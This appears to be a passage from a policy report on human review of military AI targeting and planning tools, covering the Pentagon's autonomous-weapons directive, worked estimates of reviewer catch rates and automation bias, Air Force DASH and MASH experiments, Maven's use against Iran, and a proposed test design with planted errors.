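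Even military officers have misread the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel who said in 2021 that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack, and says he was "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a department official made a similar claim to reporters in June 2026. The official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive sets out how an autonomous weapon can be approved. For most such weapons, three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before fielding.

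The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people, such as the Maven Smart System, or a chat model that drafts a strike plan. Their users therefore can't count on the directive's requirements that operators' screens be easy to understand, show the system's status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible, but an operator can still miss a mistake on a clear screen.

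For weapons, the directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, but it gives no numerical values. The under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of these weapons except the AI. For the AI, the under secretary's office works with CDAO on testable requirements for carrying out the ethical principles and the responsible AI strategy.

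The directive may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an updated version by September 3 and a review every year after that. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text in August, and no new version appears to have followed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a modest update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

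Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the phrase from weapons to planning tools, but NOTUS notes that the bill doesn't explain what such judgement would look like.

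### How often reviewers catch errors

Whether review works depends on two rates: the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject (the catch rate, c) and the share of right ones that they reject by mistake (g). If a share e of the machine's recommendations is wrong, then after review

share of approved recommendations that are wrong = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − g))

If 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors and wrongly reject 10% of the correct targets will approve 10 wrong targets and 855 correct ones. Review reduces the error rate from 5% to 1.2%, but 95 correct targets are rejected.

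That is a large improvement, but somebody still has to decide whether 1.2% is acceptable, and nobody can calculate the catch rate without knowing which recommendations were wrong. Human review thus depends on a threshold and a test oracle, the two things it was supposed to make unnecessary. The White House memorandum has the same problem, because it defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required", which presupposes a requirement. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, which a reviewer can provide only for the errors they notice.

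The information reviewers have matters as much as their skill. Early in Operation Epic Fury, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school that had been labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whatever part AI played, a reviewer who checked the target against the same data would have found no discrepancy. Ramos faced a similar problem when several sources agreed but were wrong. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs a source that doesn't contain it, such as a recent photograph of the building.

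### Time and automation bias

Reviewers also need enough time to intervene. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens that time (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The studies of agents also raised doubts about whether a person can follow a system and intervene before it acts.

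Faster output could cancel out the benefit of a more accurate model. In a hypothetical unit, ten reviewers on twelve-hour shifts have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations a day. New software then produces 10,000 a day and halves the error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, which leaves the reviewers 43 seconds for each one. If the share of wrong targets they catch falls from 80% to 30%, they will approve 175 wrong targets a day instead of 10. If they also reject 10% of correct targets in both cases, the share of approved targets that are wrong rises from 1.2% to 2.0%. These review rates are invented, and real catch rates could fall more or less steeply. A unit that hasn't measured its own can't know whether faster software has made its strikes more or less accurate.

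Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence points the other way, can lower the catch rate however much time there is. To measure it, testers need to know how reviewers would have decided without the machine. They could show analysts similar cases in three ways, perhaps with these results:

| What the analyst sees | Correct decisions (invented) |
|---|---|
| The evidence alone | 85% |
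| The evidence and a correct recommendation | 95% |
| The evidence and a wrong recommendation | 60% |

The drop from 85% to 60% is the automation bias, but the tool can still be worth using. If the model is right in 90% of cases, analysts who use it decide correctly 91.5% of the time (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%), compared with 85% when they work alone. If the model's accuracy falls below about 71%, perhaps because of snow, they would do better without it.

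With these figures, once the model is right more than about 92% of the time, analysts make fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted every recommendation, because they reject more good advice than bad. That alone wouldn't justify removing them, since the few errors they catch may be the most serious. But a department that relies on review should know whether its reviewers improve decisions, and it can't learn this from an assurance that a human is in the loop.

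Good reviewers trust the machine more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. How often they accept its advice doesn't measure this. Two units could each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and accept 900. One might reject exactly the 100 wrong ones, while the other accepts 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, letting 90 errors through. The department's AI testing manual covers how well users can predict a system's behaviour, which is close to what matters, but it doesn't set the share of errors that reviewers must catch.

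### The Air Force's experiments with battle managers

The Air Force has tested people and AI working together in a series of Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Nellis Air Force Base announced the end of the second sprint in September 2025 and wrote in the headline that AI "boosts battle management speed and accuracy".

Accuracy is harder to define than speed. An officer might call a course of action (a proposed way to carry out a mission) valid because the aircraft has enough fuel and carries a suitable weapon. Showing that the plan would beat an enemy who reacts is much harder. An accuracy figure means little without the scoring rule, who the judges were and some assurance that they didn't know which options came from a machine.

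The follow-up, a two-week experiment called MASH, took place in Las Vegas in May 2026, and the Air Force published its account on June 30. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes how it combined software from the first three DASH events, each of which had dealt with a single kind of decision. Six company teams and one military team built tools for three linked steps:

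- recommending what actions forces could take against a target
- ranking the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each desired effect
- adding the support that each choice would need, to make a full course of action

Air Force and Space Force personnel operated the tools and served as "expert evaluators". They looked for weaknesses in the AI's reasoning and reported what they found to developers sitting directly behind them, who changed the software during the event.

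The clearest result is one captain's account of how much faster the team worked with the tool. A week earlier, the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, it completed five or six in the same time. The tool probably explains much of this large difference, but the team had also had a week's practice, and Henley doesn't say whether the later taskings were equally hard. Henley also mentions no second team that practised for the same week without the tool, which would have separated the effect of the tool from that of practice.

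There is less evidence on quality. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the Air Force Research Laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase in the volume and quality" of the courses of action submitted in the second week. The account gives no figure or scoring rule for quality, and the only evaluators it names are the participants, who had helped to shape the tools. Working closely with the developers is a good way to find and fix faults, but not to measure how many remain, because people who have spent two weeks improving a tool may judge it kindly. The account also doesn't give the number of bad options they caught or missed.

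Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiment, wants computers to consider every possible effect so that staff can offer a commander the "highest quality menu of decisions". A commander who sees three options can reject a bad one, but may never learn that the software left out a better one. As with a fact missing from a summary, nothing on the menu would prompt the commander to look for it.

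### What Maven's pace reveals about review

The war with Iran involved far more decisions than any of these experiments. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. The Maven Smart System, which helped US forces strike the campaign's 13,000 targets, has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley.

The pace alone doesn't prove that nobody could have checked the targets properly. A single team reviewing all 1,000 targets one after another would have had 86 seconds for each, but fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes. Planners may also have approved many of the targets before the war began, with plenty of time for each. Early approval would carry a different risk, because a building's use can change between the review and the strike.

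The claim that timelines shrank "from days into seconds" is also little help in judging human review. If those seconds include a person's decision, the review can't have been thorough, and if they cover only the software's work, the length of the review is unknown. Stanley describes Maven's tools as amplifying human judgement, but reports no review times, rejection rates or count of errors caught. The figure of 50,000 users isn't evidence of review either, since most of them may never approve a target.

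The department could use its own logs to calculate the median review time and the share of targets rejected, if the logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each case. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying unless other evidence showed that the recommendations were nearly perfect. The number of wrong targets that reviewers approved is much harder to establish, because it requires investigations after the strikes. A military spokesperson admitted to Airwars that the military can't tell whether it used AI in particular strikes, which suggests that the necessary records may not exist.

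### Testing the reviewer and the machine together

Testers would have to measure the people and the software as one system to settle whether human review can replace a success criterion. They would recruit ordinary analysts, not the tool's designers, give them a normal workload, and randomly assign them to work with or without the AI. They would also score the AI's unreviewed recommendations separately on the test range. Comparing the three sets of results would show whether analysts using the AI do better than analysts alone and better than the AI alone.

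Testers would plant targets that everyone agrees are wrong, such as a hospital, a friendly position or a building that changed hands last year. These errors should be about as rare as in real use, because reviewers who see one in every ten cases will be more alert than those who see one in a hundred. Some reviewers should get an independent source, such as fresh imagery, and others only the data the machine used. Comparing the two groups' catch rates would show how much catching errors depends on the independent source.

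If 1% of recommendations were wrong, 10,000 recommendations would contain 100 errors. Running the test on all 10,000 at three speeds (ten minutes, three minutes and one minute per case) would take about 2,300 hours, or a week's work for 60 people, which is a small effort compared with a targeting campaign.

The department would have to choose its limit on wrongly approved targets beforehand. If it allowed one wrong target in every 1,000 approved, reviewers would need to catch about 91% of the errors, assuming that they wrongly reject a tenth of the good targets. Suppose they catch 97 of 100 errors when they have ten minutes per case and 80 of 100 when they have three. The true rates would plausibly lie between about 91% and 99% at ten minutes, and between 71% and 87% at three. Three minutes would clearly be too short, while ten would probably be enough. At ten minutes per case, a unit with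 1,000 recommendations a day would need 14 reviewers on twelve-hour shifts, or it would have to reduce the number of recommendations.

The June memorandum ordered officials to submit, by October 3, standard methods for testing national security AI, for review before any publication. Those methods could include a test like this one, though none appears to be public yet.

Planted errors work well for testing reviews of targets because people can agree that a hospital is the wrong target. They work less well for evacuation plans or campaign advice, where competent officers disagree about what counts as a mistake. Testers could plant obvious faults, such as a convoy without enough fuel, and measure how often reviewers catch them. For subtler faults, a panel could compare plans made with and without AI, without knowing which were which, and rate them by rules fixed in advance. If the panel clearly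 preferred the plans made with AI, that would be a reason to field the tool, but it wouldn't show how often reviewers catch subtle faults, because the panel couldn't say which of the approved plans were wrong.
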